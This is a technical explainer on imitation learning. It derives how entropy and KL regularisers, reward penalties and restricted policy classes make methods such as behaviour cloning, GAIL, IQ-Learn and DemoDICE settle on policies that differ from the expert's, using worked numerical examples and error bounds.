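# How regularisation and a restricted policy class move imitation learning away from the expert

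## Imitation learning and the ways a learner can end up different from its expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, such as a human driver, a robot's controller or a larger language model. The learner never sees a score for its own performance. It has only examples of what the expert did or, in some versions, the chance to ask the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that many tasks, such as robotic grasping, are simple to demonstrate but hard to write a reward for. Engineers have used imitation learning for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game playing, and training a language model on example text is also a form of it.

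Even with unlimited examples and a perfect training procedure, two common design choices can make a learner differ from its expert. The designer may add a *regulariser*, a term in the training objective that favours some policies or reward functions regardless of what the examples show. The designer also has to restrict the learner to some set of policies, the *policy class*, and the expert may lie outside it.

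### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$ and takes an *action* $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in every state. An episode lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the *horizon*, and its sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. For a car, the state includes position, speed and surrounding traffic, and the action is a movement of the wheel or pedals. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and $H$ is the number of tokens in the response.

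Every step also carries a reward $r$, hidden from the learner. The *expected return* $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward over an episode, and the *imitation gap* is $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$, the expert's expected return minus the learner's. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is optimal, so the learner can have a higher expected return than the expert, which makes the gap negative.

The *occupancy measure* counts how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

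$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr(s_h=s,\ a_h=a \mid \pi).$$

If the reward depends only on state and action, a policy's expected return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, so two policies with equal occupancy measures have the same expected return under any such reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a version of the occupancy measure for endless tasks that discounts later steps. Each such measure belongs to exactly one policy, and dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over actions gives that policy. Occupancy also captures the effect of early actions on later states, so it can differ greatly between two policies that choose almost alike in each state.

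### Three ways to imitate

*Behaviour cloning* treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The learner picks the policy that gives the actions in recorded expert trajectories the highest total log-probability, $\sum \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of the expert's whole distribution over trajectories, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy. Next-token prediction, the standard way to train a language model, is a special case, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The method's weakness is that the learner trains only on states the expert visited. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car learning to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly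 always still braking, so the learner learns to predict braking from earlier braking. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking in a situation the recordings hardly cover, and such errors can compound over the horizon.

Interactive methods need an expert who can answer questions. The best known is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger trains a first policy on expert trajectories, runs it, and asks the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached. It adds the new pairs to the dataset, trains a fresh policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, because a poorly trained policy reaches states that a better one would never visit. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep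 Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, calls DAgger the interactive extension of behaviour cloning. The description fits, because DAgger keeps the supervised step and changes the source of the states. *On-policy distillation* applies the same idea to language models. The learner writes a response, and the expert's probabilities for that response supply the training signal (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026, *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*).

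*Adversarial imitation learning* needs no expert on call, but the learner must be able to practise in the environment. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, define it by two alternating steps: learn a reward that tells expert behaviour from learner behaviour, then improve the policy under that reward. In Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, the reward comes from a classifier $D$, and *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out its side of the contest. With $\rho_E$ for the expert's occupancy measure and $\rho_\pi$ for the learner's, the classifier solves

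$$\max_{D}\ \sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_E(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

The classifier raises this quantity by giving values near 1 to the expert's state–action pairs and near 0 to the learner's. The learner's policy lowers it by producing pairs that the classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's.

### Measuring the difference in behaviour

The three methods move the learner towards the expert but measure closeness differently. $P_E$ and $P_\pi$ are the distributions of trajectories that the expert and the learner produce. A *behavioural distance* is a distance between these two distributions, and four versions recur in the literature.

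*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, such as "the car ends up in the left lane". It runs from 0 to 1:

$$D_{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_\tau |P_E(\tau)-P_\pi(\tau)|.$$

The *squared Hellinger distance* compares square roots of probabilities:

$$D_H^2=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P_E(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

In this form, which Foster and colleagues and Rohatgi and colleagues use, the squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ ranges from 0 to 2. Hellinger distance and total variation distance go to zero together, since $\tfrac12 D_H^2\le D_{TV}\le D_H$. Theorists often prefer Hellinger because it gives sharper guarantees for training on log-probabilities.

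The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of a probability ratio, and the answer depends on whose behaviour supplies the average:

$$\text{forward: } KL(P_E\|P_\pi)=\sum_\tau P_E(\tau)\log\frac{P_E(\tau)}{P_\pi(\tau)},\qquad \text{reverse: } KL(P_\pi\|P_E)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\log\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_E(\tau)}.$$

Forward KL is infinite if the learner never does something the expert sometimes does, and reverse KL is infinite if the learner sometimes does something the expert never does.

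If an expert passes a tree on the left or the right with equal probability and a learner always goes left, the total variation between them is 0.5 and the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.59. Reverse KL is $\log 2$, about 0.69, while forward KL is infinite because the learner never goes right. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of case to classify imitation learning methods by the divergence they minimise. Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL. GAIL, leaving aside its entropy term, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two. DAgger minimises an upper bound on total variation.

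### One objective, and the class it searches

All of this fits one formula. The learner solves

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ D(\pi_E,\pi)+\lambda\,\Omega(\pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the policy class, $D$ the chosen distance, $\Omega$ the regulariser and $\lambda\ge 0$ its weight. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) puts GAIL in this shape: the Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures, minus $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy. Entropy measures how random the choice of action is, so this regulariser favours varied behaviour. Another common choice of $\Omega$ is the KL divergence from the learner to a fixed reference policy. With a uniformly random reference, that reduces to the entropy term plus a constant. When $\Omega$ is an entropy or KL penalty, $\lambda$ often goes by the name *temperature*. Some methods regularise the learned reward as well, which changes the distance $D$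 itself.

Zhou and colleagues list exploration as the usual motive for adding entropy, and protection against overfitting a small set of demonstrations as a motive for penalising the reward. Whether the regulariser moves the learner depends on how heavily $D$ penalises a mismatch. Ho and Ermon show that without any penalty on the learned reward, their method forces the learner's occupancy measure to equal the expert's, so the entropy term cannot change the result. But with finite recordings most state–action pairs never appear, and an exact match would force the learner to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced the hard constraint with a smooth penalty, which allows some departure from the expert when the gain in entropy outweighs the penalty.

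An entropy term is not always a bias, though. Zhang and colleagues split reverse KL, for a single prompt, into two parts:

$$-KL(\pi\|\pi_E)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_E]+\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

Here, including the entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ with a weight of exactly one makes the objective a distance between the learner and the expert, so the best policy is the expert itself if the policy class contains it. With other weights, the best policy is generally different, and it has a closed form for several common objectives.

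When $\Pi$ contains the expert, the problem is *realisable*; otherwise it is *misspecified*. Much of the theory has assumed the first, as Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) lists a run of recent work on the second. A class can fall short in several ways:

- Size: a language model small enough to run on a phone, trained on the answers of a much larger one, may lack the capacity to reproduce them.
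- Form: Ke and colleagues describe a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right of an obstacle. A learner whose steering must follow a single bell curve of fixed width settles between the two and drives into it.
- What the learner can see: a human driver reads hand gestures at a junction, and a self-driving car that cannot recognise them has no way to respond as the driver did.

### Four sources of error

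Espinosa-Dice and colleagues attribute the imitation gap to three errors: imperfect search within the class, a limited number of demonstrations, and misspecification. A regulariser adds a fourth. To separate them, let $\pi_\Pi$ be the policy in the class closest to the expert under $D$, and $\pi_\lambda$ the policy that minimises the regularised objective with perfect knowledge of the expert. Let $\pi_{\lambda,N}$ be the minimiser when the learner has only $N$ demonstrations, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training actually returns. Then

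$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_\Pi)}_{\text{misspecification}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_\Pi)-J(\pi_\lambda)}_{\text{regularisation bias}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_\lambda)-J(\pi_{\lambda,N})}_{\text{finite data}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_{\lambda,N})-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

More compute and better search can reduce *optimisation error*, although training a neural network is not guaranteed to reach the minimum. *Finite-data error* shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. For behaviour cloning in a finite, realisable class, Foster and colleagues bound the squared Hellinger distance by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, so doubling the data halves the bound.

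More data does not remove *misspecification error*, and more compute helps only if the designer uses it for a larger policy class. No amount of compute lets a car respond to gestures that its sensors miss. Some training methods also fail to find the policy in the class that is closest to the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues use *approximation factor* for the multiple by which the learned policy's distance from the expert can exceed that of the closest policy, and this factor depends on the training method.

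*Regularisation bias* also persists however much data the learner has, if $\lambda$ stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues prove an error bound that falls roughly as $1/K+1/N$, with $K$ episodes of practice and $N$ expert trajectories, but they measure error on the regularised objective at fixed strength. More data bring the learner to the optimum of that objective, which need not be the expert. The designer can remedy this by lowering $\lambda$ as data accumulate.

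Any of the four terms can be negative. For example, the bias from a penalty that keeps the learner close to a good reference policy can be useful, because it may raise the learner's return above that of a careless expert.

### Distance and gap

Suppose the total reward of every trajectory lies between 0 and $R$. The imitation gap is then the sum of $(P_E(\tau)-P_\pi(\tau))$ times the total reward of $\tau$. The sum is largest when each trajectory that the expert produces more often earns $R$ and every other earns nothing, which gives

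$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le R\cdot D_{TV}(P_E,P_\pi).$$

A small behavioural distance therefore guarantees a small gap relative to $R$, whatever the reward. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the bound is exact for the worst reward when states keep a record of the past, as they do in text generation. The absolute gap also depends on $R$. If each of 500 steps can earn up to 1, a total variation of 0.01 still allows a gap of 5. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove another bound, $4R\cdot D_H^2$, which lets the guaranteed gap shrink in proportion to $1/N$.

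A large distance from the expert does not imply a large gap in reward. The learner that always passes the tree on the left behaves the same way whatever the reward, and its distance from the expert is always 0.5, but the gap depends on which routes are rewarded. If both routes are safe, the gap is zero. If only the right-hand route earns a reward of 1, the gap is 0.5, the largest the bound allows. If only the left-hand route does, the learner beats the expert by 0.5.

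Zhang and colleagues draw a similar contrast between two restricted learners. The expert picks points on a plane from a normal distribution centred on (−2, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. A point earns 1 if its vertical coordinate is at least zero, so the expert succeeds 97.7% of the time. One learner must centre its points on the vertical axis. The centre closest to the expert in reverse KL is (0, 2), and this learner also succeeds 97.7% of the time, although its total variation from the expert is about 0.68. The other learner's centre must have equal coordinates, so the closest it can get is (0, 0), where it succeeds half the time and its total variation is about 0.84. Both learners differ greatly from the expert, but only the second differs in a way that lowers its reward. Similarly, a strong language model may solve a mathematics problem directly while a weaker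 one reaches the same answer by trial and error. A test that checks only the answers would miss this difference, but a user who cares about style or caution would notice it.

### Kinds of evidence

A derivation identifies exactly which policy minimises a stated objective, assuming that training finds the minimum. Worst-case bounds cover every problem that meets their conditions, but the examples that prove them tight are often environments built for the purpose, and the error on ordinary tasks may be much smaller. Controlled experiments vary the regulariser or the policy class while holding the rest fixed, so they can show what causes a difference, at least on the tasks tested. Spencer and colleagues found that the benchmarks common in 2021 were realisable and that plain behaviour cloning solved them well, so studying misspecification on them requires deliberately restricting the learner.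 Observations of trained systems measure how much the learner differs from the expert in actual use, but they don't separate the four sources of error.

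## Derivations: the policy a regularised objective selects

Suppose the learner has unlimited demonstrations, can represent any policy, and finds the exact minimum of its objective. Finite data, misspecification and imperfect optimisation then contribute nothing, so any remaining difference from the expert is regularisation bias. An example with one state and two actions is enough to calculate this bias. The expert takes the *common action* with probability 0.9 and the *rare action* with probability 0.1.

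### Geometric and arithmetic averages

Take reverse KL as the distance and subtract $\lambda$ times the entropy:

$$\min_\pi\ KL(\pi\|\pi_E)-\lambda\mathcal{H}(\pi)=\min_\pi\ (1+\lambda)\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi_E(a).$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so add a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for that constraint and set the derivative for each action to zero. This gives $(1+\lambda)(\log\pi(a)+1)-\log\pi_E(a)+\nu=0$. Hence $\log\pi(a)$ equals $\log\pi_E(a)/(1+\lambda)$ plus a constant, and

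$$\pi_\lambda(a)\propto\pi_E(a)^{1/(1+\lambda)}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the exponent is one half. The square roots of the expert's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, are about 0.949 and 0.316, a ratio of 3 to 1, so the learner takes the two actions with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The learner's policy is a geometric average of the expert's policy and the uniform one. It keeps the expert's ranking of the actions and never takes an action that the expert never takes, so the learner copies a deterministic expert exactly at any $\lambda$.

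Reverse KL already contains entropy with a weight of one, so the total entropy weight in the formula above is $1+\lambda$. A total weight below one biases the learner toward the common action rather than away from it. The learner takes that action 98.8% of the time when the total weight is one half, and always takes it when there is no entropy term.

Forward KL leads to a different kind of average. Let $u$ be the uniform policy and penalise the forward KL from $u$ to the learner:

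$$\min_\pi\ KL(\pi_E\|\pi)+\lambda\,KL(u\|\pi)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_\lambda(a)=\frac{\pi_E(a)+\lambda u(a)}{1+\lambda}.$$

The result follows because the objective is, up to constants, the log-loss on data drawn from the expert and from $u$ in proportions 1 to $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the learner chooses the two actions with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30. The penalty gives every action some probability, including actions the expert never takes, so the learned policy is random even when the expert is deterministic. Label smoothing, which is common in training classifiers, has the same effect.

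Behaviour cloning with an entropy bonus combines forward KL with the entropy term. The policy it selects has no formula this simple, but solving for it numerically at $\lambda=1$ gives 0.71/0.29.

### Ten steps instead of one

If the same choice comes up ten times in an episode, the expert takes the common action all ten times in 35% of episodes. A learner that chooses this action with probability 0.75 does so in 5.6% of episodes, and one that chooses it with probability 0.70 does so in 2.8%. The learners' total variation distances from the expert rise from 0.15 and 0.20 for a single choice to 0.49 and 0.59 for the whole episode.

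The effect on return depends on the reward. If only the common action is rewarded, with 1 each time, the expert's expected return is 9 and the two learners' are 7.5 and 7. If only the rare action is rewarded, also with 1 each time, the learners' expected returns are higher than the expert's by 1.5 and 2.

These figures assume that the learner makes each choice independently. Independent choices are optimal for the geometric average, because KL and entropy both add up over the steps. If the learner can remember its earlier actions and the penalty applies to whole trajectories, the minimiser for the arithmetic average is instead a mixture of trajectories, in which the learner follows the expert throughout half the episodes and acts uniformly at random throughout the other half. The learner still takes three rare actions per episode on average, but it takes the common action all ten times in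 17% of episodes. After nine common actions in a row, it takes a tenth with probability 0.898, almost exactly as the expert would.

Entropy can have a much larger effect when an action changes what comes later. Suppose the common action leads to a state with only one continuation, and the rare action leads to a state where the expert picks evenly among 100. If the environment is deterministic, the geometric formula applies to whole trajectories. At $\lambda=1$ the common trajectory has weight $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$, and each of the 100 rare ones has weight $\sqrt{0.001}\approx0.032$, for a total of 3.16. The learner therefore takes the expert's rare action 77% of the time, because the objective rewards variety over the whole episode and that action leads to more choices. GAIL's entropy term also adds up over the episode, so it too favours actions that lead to more varied futures.

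### A reference policy in place of the uniform one

Replacing the uniform policy with a reference policy $\pi_0$ barely changes the algebra. With reverse KL for both terms, the learner's policy is proportional to $\pi_E^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,\pi_0^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$. With forward KL for both terms, it is $(\pi_E+\lambda\pi_0)/(1+\lambda)$.

The direction of the bias now depends on the reference. If $\pi_0$ takes the common action 99% of the time, then at $\lambda=1$ the learner takes it 96.8% of the time under reverse KL and 94.5% under forward KL, so in both cases it is more predictable than the expert. The two differ most when the reference never takes the rare action. Reverse KL's geometric average then drops that action completely, however small $\lambda$ is, while forward KL's arithmetic average at $\lambda=1$ keeps it at 5%. This difference matters more than the average distance would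 suggest if the rare action is a driver's emergency stop.

DemoDICE has a reference of this kind in its objective. It is a method for learning from a few expert demonstrations and a larger collection of recordings of mixed quality, without further practice. Let $d_E$ be the expert's distribution over state–action pairs and $d_U$ the distribution in all the recordings pooled together. DemoDICE solves

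$$d^\star=\arg\min_d\ KL(d\|d_E)+\lambda\,KL(d\|d_U)$$

over the distributions that some policy could produce. It then runs behaviour cloning on the pooled recordings and weights each pair by $d^\star/d_U$.

In the example, suppose the expert's common action makes up only 30% of the pooled recordings. At $\lambda=1$, $d^\star$ is 0.66/0.34, the weights are about 2.2 and 0.48, and cloning with those weights gives a learner that takes the common action with probability 0.66. Weights of $d_E/d_U$, which are 3 and 0.14, would have recovered the expert's 0.9. More recordings of the same mix do not remove the bias, which is present even when DemoDICE is given both distributions exactly.

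### How a penalty on the reward becomes a distance

Adversarial methods also regularise the reward they learn. Ho and Ermon worked out what that does to the policy. They start from a procedure with two stages. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the expert outscores every other policy, with entropy counting towards the score, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward. A convex function $\psi$ penalises some rewards more than others. Written with rewards instead of their costs, the whole procedure solves

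$$\min_\pi\max_r\ \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)-\lambda\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

The expression is concave in the reward and convex in the occupancy measure, so taking the maximum or the minimum first leads to the same solution. The entropy term does not involve $r$. What remains of the inner maximum is, by definition, the *convex conjugate* of $\psi$, $\psi^*(x)=\max_r\{\sum x\,r-\psi(r)\}$, evaluated at the difference between the two occupancy measures. The learner's policy therefore solves

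$$\min_\pi\ \psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)-\lambda\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

Choosing a penalty on the reward thus amounts to choosing how the learner measures its distance from the expert.

If $\psi$ is constant, all rewards are equally acceptable. Wherever the two occupancy measures differ, a large enough reward can make the difference in expected reward arbitrarily large, so $\psi^*$ is infinite unless they match. The entropy term is finite and cannot offset this, so the learner matches the expert for any $\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ affects only the reward, because a stronger entropy term is cancelled by a larger difference in reward between actions. In the example, keeping the learner at 0.9/0.1 requires the reward for the common action to exceed the reward for the rare one by $\lambda\log 9\approx2.2\lambda$.

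The same cancellation happens with penalties other than entropy. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) shows that for any strongly convex penalty on the policy, there is a reward that makes the expert the unique best policy once the penalty is included. This reward turns the learner's objective into a *Bregman divergence* from the expert, which is the height of the penalty function above its tangent at the expert's policy. For entropy with a weight of one, the reward is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ and the divergence is reverse KL.

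With other choices of $\psi$ the cancellation can fail. For example, a designer may allow only rewards in some class $\mathcal{R}$ by setting the penalty to zero inside the class and infinity outside it. The distance is then the largest imitation gap under any reward in $\mathcal{R}$. Older apprenticeship-learning methods used rewards built from a few hand-designed features. If no feature distinguishes the two actions in the example, no reward in the class can either, and any entropy term, however small, moves the learner to 0.5/0.5. Ho and Ermon say such methods often fail to imitate the expert because of this kind of restriction.

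GAIL's own penalty allows any positive reward (a negative cost in Ho and Ermon's terms). It is an average over the expert's state–action pairs, is mild when those pairs earn a large reward, and grows without limit as their reward falls towards zero. Its conjugate is the best score a classifier can reach in telling the learner from the expert. Up to a constant, this score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Ho and Ermon write as the sum of two KL divergences to the average distribution. They say this objective can imitate expert policies exactly. That is true at $\lambda=0$, but in the example the solution is 0.86/0.14 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.65/0.35 at $\lambda=1$. The bias must have been tiny in their experiments, since they used no entropy term on eight of nine control tasks and a weight of 0.001 on the ninth. That weight would move the expert's 0.9 to 0.8996.

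The duality also works in the other direction. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that a policy that is optimal for a concave regularised objective is also optimal, without a regulariser, for a worst-case reward. An adversary picks that reward and is penalised for moving it away from the original. In the example, an original reward of $\log\pi_E$ and a total entropy weight of 2 give the 0.75/0.25 policy. The adversary shifts the two rewards until they are equal, so 0.75/0.25 is as good as any other policy. This supports accepting some bias if the learned reward may be wrong, but it doesn't help someone who needs the learner to behave like the expert.

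### Quadratic penalties

Several later methods penalise the square of the reward. IQ-Learn (inverse soft Q-learning) averages the square over the expert's state–action pairs, with weight $c$. Maximising over the reward separately for each pair gives the distance

$$\frac{1}{4c}\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)^2}{\rho_E(s,a)},$$

a chi-squared divergence. It has no upper limit. Where the expert hardly ever goes, the denominator is close to zero and the best reward heads towards minus infinity. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, report that this made training unstable with continuous actions, and that IQ-Learn's working code therefore averaged the penalty over the expert's and the learner's pairs together. They derived what the changed penalty does. With equal shares the distance becomes

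$$\frac{1}{2c}\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)^2}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

and the best reward always stays between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. The weight $c$ therefore sets the scale of the reward, and with it how strongly the learner feels a given amount of entropy.

The change makes part of the penalty depend on the learner's own behaviour, so a policy that maximises learned reward plus entropy no longer solves the full problem. IQ-Learn did not correct for this. Al-Hafez and colleagues add a learned correction for the missing term. Their final algorithm also sets a fixed target for the value of expert actions, which they acknowledge introduces a bias towards the expert's data and is not strictly equivalent to the original objective. An exact formula for the minimiser therefore only approximately describes what such an implementation learns.

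The table gives the probability of the common action under each objective in the example. The expert takes this action with probability 0.90. The distances have different scales, so an entropy weight of 1 is not equally strong in every row.

| Objective | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, entropy term | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Forward KL, entropy term | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
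| Forward KL, forward-KL penalty towards uniform | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GAIL (Jensen–Shannon), entropy term | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| IQ-Learn, $c=0.5$, entropy term | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| LS-IQ, $c=0.5$, entropy term | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Any reward between −1 and 1, entropy term | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The last row is the only one in which a small entropy term has no effect at all.

### Temperature as a hidden restriction on the policy class

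With a bounded reward, entropy leaves the learner alone up to a point and then starts to move it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a theorem that explains why. For a single choice the proof takes two lines. Given a reward $r$ and a temperature $\lambda$, the policy that maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times entropy is

$$\pi_r(a)=\frac{e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\lambda}},$$

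and the best achievable score is $J^\star(r)=\lambda\log\sum_b e^{r(b)/\lambda}$. Taking the logarithm of the first expression and rearranging gives

$$J^\star(r)-r(a)=-\lambda\log\pi_r(a).$$

Averaging both sides over the expert's actions makes the left side equal, up to a constant, to the loss that entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning minimises. That loss is how far the expert falls short of the best score under $r$. The right side becomes $\lambda$ times the behaviour-cloning loss of $\pi_r$. Both methods therefore choose the same policy, as long as behaviour cloning searches only the policies that some reward in the class can induce.

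Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this to full episodes. The two methods always agree with unlimited data, and they agree with finite data if the environment is deterministic. With finite data and a stochastic environment, their losses differ by the gap between the value of the state the expert reached and the value expected before the transition. This gap averages to zero, but it makes the maximum-likelihood version harder to optimise, while the adversarial version stays convex. Conversely, cloning over any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities is the same as inverse reinforcement learning with $\lambda\log\pi$ as the available rewards.

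A designer who sets a temperature and a range of rewards therefore also chooses a policy class. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the rewards of the two actions in the example can differ by at most 2, so the ratio of their probabilities cannot exceed $e^{2/\lambda}$. At temperature 2 that ratio is $e\approx2.72$, and no action can have a probability above about 0.73. Even with a neural network of unlimited capacity, the learner can get no closer than this to the expert's 0.9. Matching the expert requires a reward difference of about $2.2\lambda$, which is possible only at a temperature of 0.91 or less.

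More actions make the restriction tighter. Suppose an expert always picks the same token from a vocabulary of about 22,000, and the temperature is only 0.2. The reward can make the right token at most $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as likely as each wrong one, but there are about 22,000 wrong ones, so the learner picks the right token only about half the time. With two actions and the same temperature, it would pick the right one 99.995% of the time.

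In longer tasks, later rewards can loosen the restriction. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe every reward that reproduces a given expert at temperature $\lambda$. Each has the form

$$r(s,a)=f(s)+\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards, and $f$ any function of the state (subject to a mild technical condition). If the common action leads to a better state, the last term can supply part of the $2.2\lambda$ and the immediate reward need not supply all of it. In the one-state example both actions lead to the same place, so $f$ cancels. The hidden restriction is therefore strictest for choices with no later consequences, such as matters of style.

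Ho and Ermon noted that multiplying every reward in the class by a constant changes the strength of the entropy term. Doubling the range of rewards has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature, so reporting only one of them gives little information about the bias.

The theorem also explains the rest of the table. The penalties in GAIL and IQ-Learn do not cap the difference between two actions' rewards, so they do not rule out the expert's policy. But that policy requires a reward difference of $2.2\lambda$, which incurs a penalty, so even a small entropy term lowers the optimal probability to slightly below 0.9.

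This way of restricting a learner can be useful. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend inverse reinforcement learning when a simple reward explains an expert whose policy would be hard to write down, and behaviour cloning when the policy is simple but no reward in the class produces it. When the expert lies outside the hidden class, the adversarial learner finds the member of that class closest to the expert in forward KL. The next section discusses this kind of projection.

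### From the regularised gap to the actual gap

We can know the minimiser without knowing how quickly a learner reaches it. Zhou and colleagues study an algorithm that combines both kinds of regulariser: a KL penalty of weight $\tau$ on the policy, where $\tau$ corresponds to $\lambda$, and a quadratic penalty of weight $\alpha$ on the reward, averaged over expert and learner as in LS-IQ. In each round, the algorithm plans a policy, runs it for one episode, and updates the reward using that episode and the same fixed set of demonstrations.

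Their error bound of $1/K+1/N$, where $K$ is the number of practice episodes and $N$ the number of demonstrations, holds even when the expert acts at random. For an unregularised objective, the general bounds for such experts fall only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The faster rate is possible because the two penalties add curvature to the objective. Zhou and colleagues warn, however, that this rate does not directly carry over to the ordinary imitation gap, because one must also account for the regularisation bias and for how the bound depends on $\tau$ and $\alpha$. They also cite known lower bounds that rule out a $1/N$ rate for the ordinary gap in general.

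The paper does not convert one gap into the other, but a conversion follows from its objective. What comes next is a derivation and not one of the paper's theorems. Take a uniform reference policy and let $J_r(\pi)$ be the ordinary expected return under a reward $r$ with values in $[-1,1]$. The objective is

$$L(\pi,r)=J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)+\tau\big(\mathcal{H}(\pi_E)-\mathcal{H}(\pi)\big)-\psi_\pi(r),$$

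where entropy is totalled over the episode and $\psi_\pi(r)$ is the quadratic penalty. Because no squared reward exceeds 1, the penalty lies between 0 and $\alpha H/2$. Let $(\pi^\star,r^\star)$ be the solution, at which neither the policy nor the reward can improve its side of the objective. For every reward $r$ in the class,

$$L(\pi^\star,r)\ \le\ L(\pi^\star,r^\star)\ \le\ L(\pi_E,r^\star)\ \le\ 0.$$

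The first inequality holds because $r^\star$ is the best reward against $\pi^\star$, and the second because $\pi^\star$ is the best policy against $r^\star$. In the third, the expert faces itself, so everything cancels except the penalty, which has a minus sign. Writing out $L(\pi^\star,r)\le0$ and moving the regularisers to the right gives

$$J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi^\star)\ \le\ \tau\big(\mathcal{H}(\pi^\star)-\mathcal{H}(\pi_E)\big)+\psi_{\pi^\star}(r)\ \le\ \tau H\log|A|+\frac{\alpha H}{2},$$

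where $|A|$ is the number of actions. If training stops at a regularised gap of $\varepsilon$ instead of the exact solution, $\varepsilon$ is added to the right side. The true reward must belong to the reward class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound with the same entropy term for their own setting, where it also applies only to rewards in the class.

With ten steps, two actions and $\tau=\alpha=1$, the bound is $6.9+5=11.9$, while the largest possible gap is 20. The exact solution in the example gives the common action probability 0.72, as in the LS-IQ row of the table, and its gap under the least favourable reward is 3.6. With $\tau=\alpha=0.1$, the bound falls to 1.19, the probability of the common action rises to 0.898, and the gap falls to 0.04.

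The bound is loose here because it adds the effects of the two penalties, but the bias in the example depends on having both. Without the entropy term, the quadratic penalty only changes how the learner measures distance, and the expert is still the closest policy to itself. Without the quadratic penalty, a reward between −1 and 1 can hold the learner at 0.9 for any $\tau$ up to 0.91. The bound is much tighter on other problems. In the 22,000-token example, with $\tau=0.2$ and $\alpha=0$, it gives 2.0 and the actual gap is 1.

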